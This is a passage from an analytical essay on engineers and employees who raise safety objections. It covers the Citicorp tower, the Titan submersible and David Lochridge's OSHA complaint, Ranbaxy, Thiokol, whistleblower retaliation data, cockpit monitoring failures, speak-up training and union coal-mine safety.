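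Diane Hartley, an engineering student at Princeton, came much closer to the problem. According to Holland's *This New York skyscraper had a 1-in-16 chance of collapse*, she calculated that quartering winds, which strike a corner and push on two sides at once, produced 42% more stress than winds striking one face. Whitbeck and Plosky's *William LeMessurier* (2006) reports that she asked the firm for its calculations. A junior engineer promised to send them but never did, and assured her that the building was safe. She deferred to him and quoted him in her thesis. Nobody knows whether her question reached LeMessurier, whose recollections were inconsistent.

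LeMessurier rechecked the braces while preparing a class on the tower. He found that a quartering wind increased the force in half of them by 40%. The load on the bolts rose by a far larger percentage, because they hold only the part of the wind's pull that the building's weight doesn't offset. For example, if a head-on wind pulls on a joint with a force of 100 and the weight presses it together with a force of 75, the bolts have to hold 25. If the wind's pull rises to 140, the weight still offsets only 75, so the bolts have to hold 65, an increase of 160%.

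The New York office had ignored quartering winds when it approved the bolts. It had also classified the braces so that their joints were exempt from a standard safety factor. LeMessurier took his figures to Alan Davenport, who had run the original wind-tunnel tests, and Davenport's team thought the forces could be even higher. LeMessurier then calculated that a storm strong enough to bring down the tower would occur about once every 55 years, or once every 16 years if a power cut stopped the tuned mass damper, a 410-ton block that reduced swaying.

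At least one person in the firm disputed that LeMessurier had been unaware of these problems. In *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case*, Kremer quotes a colleague of LeMessurier's who said that LeMessurier had studied quartering winds early on and decided they did not govern the design. The colleague also said he had discussed the switch to bolts with LeMessurier.

### Welding at night

LeMessurier considered keeping quiet, but on 31 July he began telling lawyers and insurers. On 2 August he and the architect, Hugh Stubbins, met John Reed, an executive vice president of Citicorp with an engineering background. Reed asked what the repairs would cost, and LeMessurier guessed a million dollars. That same day the bank's chairman, Walter Wriston, came to LeMessurier's office and offered his support.

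Carpenters built plywood enclosures around the joints in the early evening, and welders worked inside them from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. They welded two-inch-thick steel plates over more than 200 joints while tenants kept using the building by day. City officials knew about the danger and planned with the Red Cross to evacuate the neighbourhood if a storm came, but the public did not know. Citicorp said in a press release that engineers had assured it there was no danger, and a newspaper strike then kept most reporters from asking more. On 1 September, with the repairs unfinished, Hurricane Ella headed for New York before turning out to sea. The welders finished in October, and the story stayed secret until 1995.

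### Whether the tower was in danger

In *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section* (2019), Park, Duthinh and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) challenged the reason for the repairs. They used wind-tunnel data for a tower of similar proportions to calculate the load on each part of a similar frame, and found that corner winds put 20% to 30% less demand on the main braces and columns than face winds did.

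They did not have the original test data or a complete set of blueprints, and they left out the effect of neighbouring buildings. Duthinh later obtained wind-tunnel results for the real tower and, in *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*, gave a likely explanation for LeMessurier's alarm. LeMessurier appears to have treated a wind hitting the tower's corner as two full-strength winds pushing steadily on two faces at once, which doubles the force in some braces. The actual forces fluctuate, and their peaks do not coincide.

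NIST's *Blown Away* concluded that if the tower was safe in head-on winds, it was safe in quartering winds too, whether its joints were bolted or welded. It did not establish that the tower was safe in head-on winds, because the researchers sized the parts of their model themselves and did not test the strength of the bolts in the real building. If the New York office had wrongly left out a safety factor, the joints could have been too weak in any wind. According to Holland, LeMessurier thought each joint needed 14 bolts and found only four. The new studies remove his main reason for expecting a collapse, but they don't show that the original joints were strong enough.

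LeMessurier got the tower repaired, but it is much less clear that the repairs prevented a collapse. Later storms cannot show whether they did, because the weaker building no longer exists. He later wrote that there had been a "100% probability of total collapse by the end of the century", but his own odds give a lower figure. At one chance in 16 each year, the probability of collapse within 22 years is 1 − (15/16)²², or about 76%, assuming the damper was always off. At one in 55, it is about 33%.

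Repairing the tower was still sensible in 1978. A leading wind expert had confirmed LeMessurier's fears, and the work cost between $4.3 million and $8 million on a building worth $175 million. The secrecy is harder to defend because it denied people nearby a choice about the risk, as Kremer argues, and it kept other engineers from checking the calculation for 17 years.

### Rank, timing and money

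Hirai and LeMessurier could reach people at the top. Hirai had helped run the company he was advising. LeMessurier and Stubbins could not get past Wriston's secretaries at first, but they saw him within a day. Challenger's engineers never reached anyone above Marshall's project managers. Access to senior managers was not enough at TEPCO, though, if Kaido is right that they knew about the plan before they shelved it.

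LeMessurier was also unusually hard to contradict because he was criticising his own design. Few people at Citicorp could credibly tell the tower's designer that it was stronger than he thought, and nobody at the bank seems to have asked him to prove that it would fall. At Boeing, by contrast, engineers could reassure a colleague who asked about MCAS.

Hirai had the advantage of arguing for a higher site before construction, when it meant changing a plan, whereas TEPCO in 2008 would have had to alter a working plant. The extra height also meant that Tohoku Electric did not have to repeat the argument when its tsunami estimate rose from 3 metres to 9.1 and then to 13.6, because the site was still high enough each time. At Fukushima Daiichi, every large increase in the estimate required another decision to spend money.

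LeMessurier had very little time because the hurricane season was under way. He succeeded partly because he offered a remedy that would take weeks, cost a small share of the building's value and let the tenants stay. Citicorp agreed to start before anyone had settled who would pay, and later accepted the $2 million that LeMessurier's insurer had agreed to cover. Boisjoly had no such repair to offer NASA in January 1986 and could only ask it to wait.

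None of these advantages depends on the engineer being right. Hartley and LeMessurier had much the same worry about quartering winds. The bank provided a crew of welders when LeMessurier, a senior engineer, raised it, although the firm had only reassured Hartley, a student. If NIST's researchers are correct, the junior engineer who told Hartley not to worry was right about those winds, although he never sent her the calculations that could have shown it.

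## Going outside the organisation: regulators, retaliation and the Titan submersible

David Lochridge was director of marine operations at OceanGate, a company in Washington state that planned to take paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called the Titan. Unlike LeMessurier, who won over a bank's chairman in a day, Lochridge lost his job within a week of taking his warning to the head of the company in January 2018. He complained to a federal agency, which never investigated. In June 2023 the Titan imploded, killing all five people on board.

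Someone whose objection fails inside an organisation can still go to a regulator, a court, legislators or the press. These outsiders may have power over the employer, but they usually know much less about the danger than the person reporting it, and the employer can retaliate while they investigate.

### Lochridge's inspection report

The Titan's hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder glued to titanium end sections. Most of what is known about the dispute over it comes from the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025). The investigators wrote with hindsight, but they also had Lochridge's original report, his dismissal letter and a recording of the argument.

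Lochridge was OceanGate's chief pilot and responsible for the safety of its crew and clients. He began inspecting the Titan in December 2017, as the engineers prepared to hand it over to his department. On 18 January he submitted a report listing 26 components that needed attention, and wrote that nobody should use the craft in trials until the company had dealt with them.

The next day he spent two hours arguing with Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive, and other managers. Lochridge wanted more tests of the hull before anyone dived in it. Rush said he had hired Lochridge for his careful approach to safety, but that it was now "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". OceanGate fired Lochridge on 23 January. The letter said that he and Rush had reached an impasse over the hull.

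Rush had heard the objection in full, and nobody at OceanGate could overrule him. He was a co-founder, the main investor and a pilot of the Titan, and several employees regarded him as the safety officer too. The board of directors mostly listened to his plans. Lochridge had already taken his objection to the top of the company, so unlike a dissenter at NASA, he had no higher level to appeal to.

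### Why no regulator had to approve the Titan

Commercial submersibles are usually classed, meaning that an independent society checks their design and construction against published standards. OceanGate never had the Titan classed, registered or inspected. The Coast Guard required a certificate for any submersible carrying a paying passenger, but OceanGate called its customers "mission specialists" and had operated its earlier craft under an exemption for research vessels.

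In 2017 an employee who was also a Coast Guard reservist warned Rush that the planned Titanic trips would be illegal. According to the reservist, Rush answered that he would register the Titan in the Bahamas and work in international waters, and that he would buy a congressman if the Coast Guard confronted him. The Bahamas required classification, so OceanGate dropped the idea. The international guidelines for passenger submersibles were voluntary.

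Richardson-Merrell could not sell thalidomide until Frances Kelsey was satisfied, but OceanGate could start diving without asking anyone. A regulator would act only if someone alerted it, and it would then have to stop a project already under way.

After a conference in February 2018, more than 20 other submersible professionals signed a letter urging Rush to follow the industry's safety practices. He telephoned the person who had started the letter and continued with his plans.

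### The complaint that nobody investigated

On 6 February 2018 Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US labour-safety agency, under the Seaman's Protection Act, which forbids employers to retaliate against seamen who report safety problems. OSHA had to decide whether OceanGate had fired him unlawfully, while the Coast Guard had jurisdiction over the submersible's safety.

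OSHA told South Carolina Public Radio (*Key witness says Titan submersible should have been stopped, he tried*, 2024) that it had promptly referred the safety allegations to the Coast Guard. It sent an e-mail on 26 February, but to someone who no longer handled such cases. The Coast Guard's forensic examination found that this person never received it, although they received and passed on other OSHA messages sent before and after. Apparently nobody at OSHA noticed that the Coast Guard had not replied. Lochridge did not contact the Coast Guard himself.

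OceanGate sued Lochridge in June, accusing him of breaking a confidentiality agreement by giving information to OSHA. The OSHA investigator later called the lawsuit "a big red flag", because companies use such suits to intimidate people who complain to the government. Many states have laws against these suits, but Washington's supreme court had struck down that state's law in 2015, and legislators did not replace it until 2021.

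Lochridge countersued. Whittle (2024) reported in *OceanGate employee who warned of Titan safety issues testifies disaster was preventable* that eight months after his complaint, OSHA still had 11 cases ahead of his. In December he gave up, citing the emotional toll, and both sides dropped their lawsuits. He said neither side gave the other anything.

OceanGate kept testing while the complaint waited.

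| 2018 | Lochridge's complaint | The Titan |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Lochridge files it with OSHA | OceanGate lowers the craft into the water for its first tests |
| 26 February | OSHA's e-mail to the Coast Guard goes astray | Crewed dives in shallow water have begun |
| 25–26 June | OceanGate sues Lochridge | The craft reaches 4,000 metres with nobody on board |
| August to early December | The complaint waits in OSHA's queue | Crews make 11 dives, the deepest to 2,487 metres |
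| 12–13 December | Lochridge withdraws it | Rush dives alone to 3,939 metres |

One day before Lochridge withdrew his complaint, Rush made the dangerous crewed test dive that Lochridge had tried to prevent. Rush survived, and OceanGate announced that the dive had validated its engineering.

### An engineering director who refused to sign

Lochridge had clashed with OceanGate's engineering director, Tony Nissen, as well as with Rush. But in the spring of 2019, Nissen refused when Rush asked him to approve that summer's trip to the Titanic. The hull seemed to be flexing too much and its sensors had set off alarms. In April a submarine owner on a test dive heard noises like gunshots and told Rush they suggested a flaw in the hull.

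Nissen's refusal led Rush to schedule more test dives. On 29 May a pilot preparing for one of them shone a light behind the hull's lining and found a crack about four feet long, running a third of the way round the hull. OceanGate cancelled the expedition and gave the loss of its support ship as the reason. It did not tell its customers or any authority about the crack, and it fired Nissen in July.

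Internal dissent may have prevented deaths in this case. If Nissen had signed, Rush might have taken customers to the Titanic in a hull that was already failing. The support ship really had withdrawn, though, so the expedition might not have gone ahead even with his signature, and the pilot who found the crack deserves some of the credit. Unlike Lochridge, Nissen could withhold a signature that Rush wanted, but this held up the expedition only because Rush chose not to go without it.

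OceanGate built a second hull and tested it on only 11 dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before taking customers to the Titanic wreck at about 3,800 metres. In July 2022 people on board heard a loud bang as the Titan neared the surface. The strain sensors gave different readings from then on, but nobody at OceanGate analysed them properly. When a contractor raised this and other concerns, a director told her, "you don't have an explorer mindset", and OceanGate sent her home early.

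The last engineering director left early in 2023 because, he testified, "the safety was being compromised way too much". Rush did not replace him. As Hirschman's account of exit would predict, the company lost one of the few people who might have refused to approve the next expedition. On 18 June the Titan imploded at a depth of more than 3,300 metres with Rush piloting it.

### Whether the Coast Guard could have stopped the dives

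The investigators listed OceanGate's "toxic workplace environment" among the main causes of the disaster, along with its design, testing and maintenance. They thought firing senior staff had discouraged others from objecting. They also concluded that OceanGate would probably have retired the hull in time if it had followed its own safety manual and encouraged employees to speak freely. The part about speaking freely seems optimistic, because Rush heard many objections and more would not have helped much unless somebody could overrule him.

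The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) likewise criticised OceanGate's engineering and its analysis of the sensor data. It also found US regulations for such craft insufficient.

Lochridge testified that the deaths might have been prevented if OSHA had investigated. The Coast Guard's investigators called the lack of a timely investigation a "missed opportunity" and said early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or abandon the Titanic trips.

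In early 2018 OceanGate was testing the Titan in Washington's coastal waters, where the Coast Guard had jurisdiction. In July, five months after OSHA's e-mail went astray, the local Coast Guard office approved another OceanGate submersible as a research vessel. If Lochridge's report had been on file there, the office would have had an obvious opportunity to ask about the Titan, five years before the fatal dive.

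But OceanGate had a history of getting around regulators. When Coast Guard officials stopped it from carrying paying passengers in an earlier craft, it changed what it called the passengers. Rush already planned to dive in international waters. The Coast Guard had no inspection standards for submersibles and few people who understood them, so an inspector might have struggled to judge a carbon-fibre hull. Lochridge had inspected the first hull, but it was a later one that imploded.

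An inspection alone would therefore probably not have been enough. It might have had more effect by scaring off the customers and investors OceanGate depended on. They had no easy way to learn what Lochridge had found, and the lawsuit gave other employees a strong reason not to tell them.

### Ranbaxy: a disclosure that led to enforcement

Dinesh Thakur could turn to a much more powerful regulator. He was an executive at Ranbaxy, an Indian company that sold generic drugs in the United States. *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013) begins his story with an urgent meeting between Thakur and his boss in August 2004. Thakur's team then gathered evidence that Ranbaxy had falsified data in its applications to regulators around the world.

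According to The Hans India, which summarises Eban's later book on the case, the evidence first went to the chief executive in a four-page report that Thakur's superior had condensed from it. Nothing happened, because the findings "were not news to Ranbaxy's top executives". When Thakur pressed the point, the company accused him of downloading pornography at work.

Thakur decided to leave. On 15 August 2005 he wrote to American officials under a false identity. After two weeks without any action, he wrote to the head of the FDA and got an immediate response. He later sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over fraudulent claims for payment and keep part of the money recovered.

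In 2008 the FDA banned about 30 Ranbaxy drugs from the United States, Business Standard reported. The next year the agency accused the company of falsifying data and stopped reviewing drugs made at one of its plants. In May 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges. It agreed to pay $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). Thakur received $48.6 million.

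Almost eight years passed between his first message and the guilty plea. The FDA took about three years to make its first major move, and the civil settlement covered substandard-drug claims submitted as late as September 2010, five years after he wrote. The ban presumably protected some patients, but it's hard to say how many, because a patient who takes a weak or badly made pill may seem not to respond to treatment.

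Thakur's evidence was also easier to act on than Lochridge's. An investigator can compare a company's application with its laboratory records to see whether somebody invented the results. Lochridge warned that an untested hull might fail at great depth, and the most direct way to check was the test that OceanGate did not want to run. Ranbaxy also needed the FDA's approval for each new drug, so the agency could hurt the company long before a court reached a verdict.

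Thakur wrote only after he had decided to leave, and he hid his name at first. Lochridge could hardly have complained anonymously, because his complaint was about his own dismissal.

Thakur said that Ranbaxy's failure to correct the problems had left him "no choice but to alert healthcare authorities" (Associated Press, *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty*, 2013). The internal report had not changed the company's conduct, but much of what he told the FDA came from preparing it.

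### How Thiokol treated its witnesses

Allan McDonald and Roger Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission in 1986 that they had opposed launching Challenger. McDonald did so unprompted, interrupting the testimony of NASA officials. Thiokol then effectively demoted both men, and Boisjoly angered the company further by reporting this to the Commission.

Members of Congress responded by introducing a resolution that would have barred Thiokol from NASA contracts while the government's chief auditor examined how the company had treated its employees. Two days later, on 16 May, Thiokol's senior executives met the two engineers and blamed them for the company's bad publicity. But the resolution was a serious threat to Thiokol, which depended heavily on NASA, and the company reversed McDonald's demotion and put him in charge of redesigning the booster motors.

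The threat worked within months, without a court finding that Thiokol had retaliated, whereas Lochridge had waited most of a year for an investigation to begin. But seven astronauts had died on live television and a presidential commission was watching. A dissenter who goes outside the organisation before an accident can rarely count on that much attention.

The pressure from Congress protected McDonald only for a time. Resentment of his testimony lingered at Thiokol, and the company gave him less prominent work during the 1990s.

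McDonald's redesigned boosters flew on 110 missions from 1988 until the shuttle retired, and none failed. The old design had destroyed one shuttle in 25 flights. At that rate, the chance of 110 flights without a booster failure would have been (24/25)¹¹⁰, or about 1%. One accident is a poor basis for estimating the old risk, but the new joint was very probably safer. NASA would have had to fix the joint whoever ran the project, but McDonald's testimony added an early, public account of how managers had overruled the engineers, which NASA's witnesses had not volunteered.

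### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Lochridge is one of the 30 people in Beri and Baker's dataset. They drew the cases at random from two public lists, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers, and the other by Wikipedia. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews and news reports.

| What happened to the whistleblower | Share of the 30 cases |
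|---|---|
| Some form of retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |

The ranges reflect missing information. There was clear evidence of retaliation in 17 of the 30 cases (57%), and counting another three unclear cases would raise the figure to 67%. The ranges do not allow for the small sample. Even if these 30 whistleblowers were typical, the true rate of retaliation could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower.

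The listed cases are probably not typical. A dismissal or a lawsuit makes a good news story, so employers may retaliate less often than the lists suggest. But the lists also leave out people whom employers punished so quickly and quietly that no reporter heard of them.

At least ten of the 15 people who first reported inside their organisation later went to an outsider. This is consistent with Thakur's story and with research on less famous whistleblowers that Beri and Baker cite.

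The dataset can't show how often reporting a danger outside the organisation works, because it contains only successful reports. Lochridge's report was successful only in a loose sense, since it had no visible effect on OceanGate before the implosion. He became well known because events seemed to prove him right. Calculating a success rate would require a list of everyone who reported a danger, including those whom regulators ignored and those who were wrong.

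### What protective laws have delivered

The share of retaliation complaints that end in the employee's favour can be a misleading measure of these laws, because official categories don't always show what happened in a case. A spreadsheet that OSHA sent to the Coast Guard in 2019 listed Lochridge's case as "Settled Other". Counting settlements as successes would include his, although he received nothing and OSHA never decided whether OceanGate had broken the law.

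Counting only formal rulings for the employee would instead understate how often employees succeed, because some employers settle on good terms to avoid losing. A useful figure would separate those settlements from cases in which the employee ran out of money or patience. It would also include people who never complained because they expected to lose. In at least 40% of Beri and Baker's cases, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act on a report.

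The law did not deter OceanGate from firing Lochridge, and the company's own letter cited the disagreement over the hull. A prohibition deters employers only if they expect somebody to enforce it soon. While a complaint is pending, the dismissed employee has no salary and may have to pay a lawyer, so delay usually favours the company.

Programmes that pay for information have a different record. Beri and Baker report that the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. It offers whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalty. In the 2024 financial year the SEC received about 24,980 tips and paid 47 people, or one for every 530 tips. Most tips are unhelpful and an award may come years after the tip that earned it, so this ratio is not a success rate, but it does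 show how much sorting a regulator has to do. Critics say the SEC's team of 30 to 50 people is far too small, and Beri and Baker want any office for AI whistleblowers to have enough staff from the start.

Rewarding whistleblowers with a share of penalties also suits fraud better than safety hazards. Thakur could receive a share because the government had paid for substandard drugs and could recover the money. In 2018 nobody had yet died in the Titan, and a regulator that stopped the dives might have collected no penalty to share.

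Since the implosion, OSHA has sent every complaint under the Seaman's Protection Act to a shared Coast Guard mailbox that duty staff monitor full-time. The Coast Guard's investigators also recommended a formal agreement on how to handle complaints that reveal a danger needing immediate action. These changes should keep another warning from getting lost in one person's inbox, but they do not shorten OSHA's queue. A seaman fired for reporting a danger may still wait months for an investigator to start on the case.

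## What studies of many cases have measured

Most of the cases described so far became known because of a disaster or a near miss. Some researchers have instead studied large numbers of airline accidents, hospitals, companies or coal mines. Few of these studies measured both how often people objected and how much harm followed. The best evidence on deaths comes from coal mines, but it is about whether a mine had a union, which is only an indirect measure of dissent.

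### Unchallenged errors in the cockpit

On an airliner, one pilot flies while the other monitors and is supposed to challenge any mistake. The captain and first officer often swap these jobs between flights, but the captain always has the final say. The first officer can object directly to the captain, so the objection can't get lost on its way up a hierarchy.

In *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board reviewed all 37 airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 that it had investigated in depth and attributed at least partly to the crew. It identified 302 errors, 70 of which were failures to monitor or challenge a colleague's mistake. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and first officers made 54 of the 70. In one case, a captain did not work out how far the remaining fuel would take the aircraft,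 and the first officer did not voice his concern in time.

Crews let bad tactical decisions pass much more often than procedural mistakes. The board recorded a failure to challenge for 28 of 51 tactical decisions, such as continuing with a landing that the captain should have abandoned, but for only 11 of 73 procedural mistakes. Unlike a skipped checklist item, which is plainly wrong, a decision is open to argument, and questioning it may look like questioning the captain's authority. Twenty of the 28 unchallenged decisions were failures to act. These are especially hard to challenge because there is no obvious moment to speak, and a first officer can keep hoping that the captain is about to act. Richmond's engineers had a similar difficulty, because managers left a pipe in place without ever clearly deciding to.

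The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, compared with about half of ordinary flights. Taken at face value, this means such an accident was about four times as likely when the captain was flying. Captains may take over when conditions are difficult, which would exaggerate the difference. But the captain was also flying in 13 of the 15 accidents that the board thought were least affected by this kind of bias. If captains flew half of such flights, the chance of their flying in 13 or more of the 15 would be about 1 in 270.

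One explanation for the imbalance is that first officers find it harder to correct captains than captains do to correct first officers. Another is that a captain who is busy flying makes worse decisions. In a NASA simulator experiment, captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were also flying the aircraft. The NTSB drew no conclusion from the imbalance.

The study covers only accidents, so the figure of 31 out of 37 can't be used to estimate how often pilots stay silent or how often a challenge works. The board could not tell whether the monitoring pilots had noticed the errors and kept quiet or had missed them. More than half of the first officers were in their first year in that job, which could have made them less willing to challenge a captain or less able to spot errors.

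### Training people to speak up

Many airlines tried to fix this with crew resource management, which trains crews to share information, question one another and make decisions together. The NTSB wanted the FAA to make this training compulsory, and agreed with FAA guidance that one course was not enough, because research had found that pilots' attitudes improved at first and then tended to slip back. The guidance recommended regular practice in simulators, with crews watching video of their own performance afterwards.

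The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 169 accidents involving major American airlines from 1983 to 1995. It judged that pilots' performance had contributed to about 30% of them, and that in about 15 the pilots had not correctly applied the principles of crew resource management. This suggests that better teamwork could have prevented some accidents, but it doesn't show how many accidents training in those principles did prevent.

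The falling death rate on American airlines doesn't show whether the training prevents accidents either. The rate fell from 0.42 passengers per million boardings in 1970–78 to 0.18 in 1986–88, but many things besides training changed. A fair test would compare trained crews with similar untrained ones, but accidents are so rare that it would take decades. The accident board's 37 cases amount to about three a year. If half of all crews had taken a course that prevented a third of these accidents, the expected totals after ten years would be about 14 accidents among the untrained crews and nine or ten among the trained ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

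Hospitals are easier to study because errors are much more common there. About one patient in ten faces a preventable safety problem, according to *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway*. A review by Chen and colleagues, summarised in PSNet's *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up* (2023), combined 11 studies of courses that taught nurses to speak up about medical errors. The nurses spoke up significantly more after training, but their attitudes and confidence did not improve significantly.

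That is encouraging, because a nervous nurse who objects helps a patient more than a confident one who says nothing. Studies that compared trained nurses with a similar untrained group also support the claim that training causes nurses to speak up. They don't show that fewer patients come to harm, which depends on how often the nurses are right and whether anyone acts on what they say.

Training does not always change behaviour much, even in a simulation. *Development and Evaluation of a “Speak-Up” Program for Patient Safety* tested a virtual-reality course on 28 nursing students and compared them with 28 others. Scores for speaking up rose in both groups, with no statistically significant difference between them. Of the 28 students on the course, 23 never spoke up in one of the easier scenarios, and 16 spoke up adequately in a harder one.

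Training employees to object also leaves out the people who have to listen to them. It would have done little for Boisjoly or Lochridge, who already objected readily. PSNet's *Interventions promoting employee "speaking-up" within healthcare workplaces* reviews 34 studies and reports that hierarchy and working relationships helped determine whether such programmes succeeded. *The Role of Nurse Managers in Promoting Psychological Safety and Patient Safety* also finds that managers' responses are central to whether nurses think it is worth raising a concern. The hospital that set up the escalation pathway concluded that communication training was not enough by itself, though it relied on a voluntary survey.

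Unlike accident investigators, hospital researchers can ask about objections that worked. *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate* surveyed healthcare trainees in Colombia, Mexico and Spain. Of the 771 with clinical experience, 68.9% said they had stopped a colleague from making an error in the previous month. More than a third said they had stayed silent in a risky situation.

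If those answers are roughly accurate, successful objections are routine and almost none of them become famous. But the trainees were describing their own conduct and may have remembered it as better than it was. Someone else might have caught many of the errors later. Stopping a colleague from picking up the wrong syringe is also much easier than persuading a manager to close a refinery unit.

### Psychological safety and the number of reports

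Much of the hospital research is about psychological safety. O'Donovan, De Brún and McAuliffe (2021), in *Healthcare Professionals Experience of Psychological Safety, Voice, and Silence*, describe it as the belief that one can safely take interpersonal risks, such as raising a concern, asking a question or giving feedback. This belief is about how other people will react, so a ward where staff feel psychologically safe can still be dangerous for patients.

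Researchers have not established that wards where staff feel free to speak up harm fewer patients, though this seems reasonable to expect. *The presence and potential impact of psychological safety in the healthcare setting* reviewed 62 studies with 32,677 participants in 19 countries. Only seven of the studies evaluated an intervention, while twice as many examined what encouraged staff to speak up or held them back. A later review, *Psychological safety and patient safety* (2025), reached no clear conclusion about how the two were related.

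According to the 2025 review, reports of safety problems are hard to interpret because they can be a sign of either high or low psychological safety. Staff may report a problem because they trust their colleagues, or perhaps because they are afraid to raise it face to face and would rather fill in a form.

As with Boeing's Speak Up reports, more reports don't necessarily mean more danger, because the number depends on how many hazards exist and what share of them people report. Suppose one hospital has 100 hazards and its staff report 20% of them, while another has 40 hazards and its staff report 75%. The first hospital receives 20 reports and the second receives 30, although the second is much safer. If staff at the first hospital came to trust their managers and reported 40% of hazards, its reports would double even though the hospital was no more dangerous.

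To get round this, researchers need a measure of harm that does not come from the reports themselves. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch used lawsuits as that measure. They studied the internal reporting systems of more than 900 public companies, using records from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines and other such systems for employers. They summarised their results in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018).

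They compared companies by how actively employees used the system. The differences below are for an increase of one standard deviation in activity, roughly the step from an average company to one more active than five in six others.

| Period after the reports | Pending lawsuits | Total value of settlements |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

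*Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (Welch and Stubben, 2020) reports that companies with more internal reports did not have noticeably more employees reporting them to regulators, and that they paid fewer government fines.

Companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits. They should have had more if reports mainly reflected how many problems a company had, so the reports must reflect something else as well. Stubben and Welch think managers used the reports to deal with problems early.

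But well-run companies may attract more reports and fewer lawsuits even if the reports change nothing. There is some reason to suspect this, since the more active companies in the study were also more profitable, and companies with weak governance were less likely to be active. The lawsuits came after the reports, which makes it less likely that lawsuits were driving the reporting. Good management could still explain both, though, because a company that was well run one year was probably well run the next. The result is therefore a correlation, and it is weak evidence about accidents, because employees were reporting theft, harassment and accounting problems as well as unsafe work. Fewer lawsuits may mean only that the company handled the harassment complaints better.

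Welch and Stubben, who had access to more than two million reports, also studied which were most useful. They found that reports with few details were particularly helpful in avoiding lawsuits and fines. Compliance officers told them that some employees send in a vague report to see whether anyone will talk to them, and tell the full story only if someone does. The manager at Bhopal who dismissed a union leader's complaint as too vague may have been rejecting this kind of report. Second-hand reports were also more valuable on average than first-hand ones, apparently because people who report their own problems often have minor complaints, such as a broken thermostat.

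### Union and non-union coal mines

Deaths are a better measure of harm than lawsuits, and mine operators can hardly hide them. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, compared injuries per hour worked at union and non-union mines among 2,645 underground US mines that produced bituminous coal between 1993 and 2010. She used statistical models to adjust for other differences, including each mine's size, age, productivity, district and recent safety record.

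| Outcome | Union mines compared with similar non-union mines | How easily it can go unreported |
|---|---|---|
| Non-traumatic injuries, such as those from repetitive strain | About 35% higher | Most easily |
| All injuries | About 15% higher | Fairly easily |
| Traumatic injuries, such as fractures and amputations | About 24% lower | With difficulty |
| Deaths | About 65% lower | Hardly at all |

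Union mines reported more injuries in total. Morantz thinks union miners suffer fewer serious injuries but report more of their minor ones, perhaps because they fear reprisals less. The estimates for serious harm are fairly imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 14–32% for traumatic injuries and 29–83% for deaths. There were 353 deaths, 75 of them at union mines.

The United Mine Workers of America, the main coal miners' union, has a safety committee at each mine. Committee members inspect the mine themselves and accompany government inspectors. In extreme cases, the union's contract with mine operators lets them shut down a hazardous section.

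Such a committee could solve several of the problems that defeated individual dissenters. At Richmond, a worker who stopped a job had to take the blame alone for a false alarm. A committee member who closes part of a mine is doing a job colleagues gave them, and a manager who wants to retaliate has to deal with the whole union. The committee also outlasts any one member, so it can keep pressing for a repair that managers have put off for years.

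The results for mines of different sizes fit this explanation. Union status was associated with about 30% fewer traumatic injuries in the largest quarter of mines, but with no clear reduction in the smaller half. Morantz suggests that unions at small mines struggle to keep a safety committee active. The extra time government inspectors spend at union mines seems unlikely to explain the lower injury rates, because her earlier work found that this difference in inspections was smallest at large mines, where the difference in safety was greatest.

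The timing is harder to interpret. From 1993 to 1998, union mines had only slightly fewer traumatic injuries than non-union mines, a difference that could have been due to chance. From 1999 onwards, they had over 30% fewer. Studies of the 1970s and 1980s had generally found no benefit from unions, or even more injuries at union mines, though poor reporting at non-union mines may account for some of those findings. Morantz thinks the most likely explanation for the later improvement is that the union needed many years to train committee members to use their powers well.

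Union and non-union mines may also differ in ways she could not measure, such as the age, experience or pay of their miners. Most researchers believe that miners are more likely to unionise where the work is dangerous, which would make unions look less effective than they are. But the operators who spend least on safety might also be the best at keeping unions out, which would make unions look more effective than they are.

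One way to deal with such differences is to follow the same mine as it gains or loses a union. Among the 164 mines that changed status, traumatic injuries were about 10% lower with a union, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were no lower in a second analysis that used more detailed data on fewer mines. Deaths were 62% lower, a statistically significant difference. Morantz puts little trust in any of these figures because the mines that changed status were unusual. About half had recently gone through a major disruption, such as a new owner or a sudden halving of production.

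The Energy Information Administration, the government agency that supplied the data on union status, does not allow Morantz to share them. Other researchers who want to check the result have to ask the agency for the data.

A causal explanation is still more plausible here than for the corporate hotlines, because the union has specific powers that could produce the difference, and the difference is largest for deaths, which are the hardest outcome to hide. If unions would have reduced deaths by 29–83% at every non-union mine, they could have prevented between 80 and 230 of the 278 deaths there. The true number would probably be lower, since the benefit seems concentrated at large mines and most non-union mines were small.

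It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from dissent. The data do not record how often a committee objected to something or closed a section, and unions also train miners and push for stricter enforcement. Separating these effects would require the committees' own records, including records of times when they threatened to close a section and the manager fixed the problem before they did.

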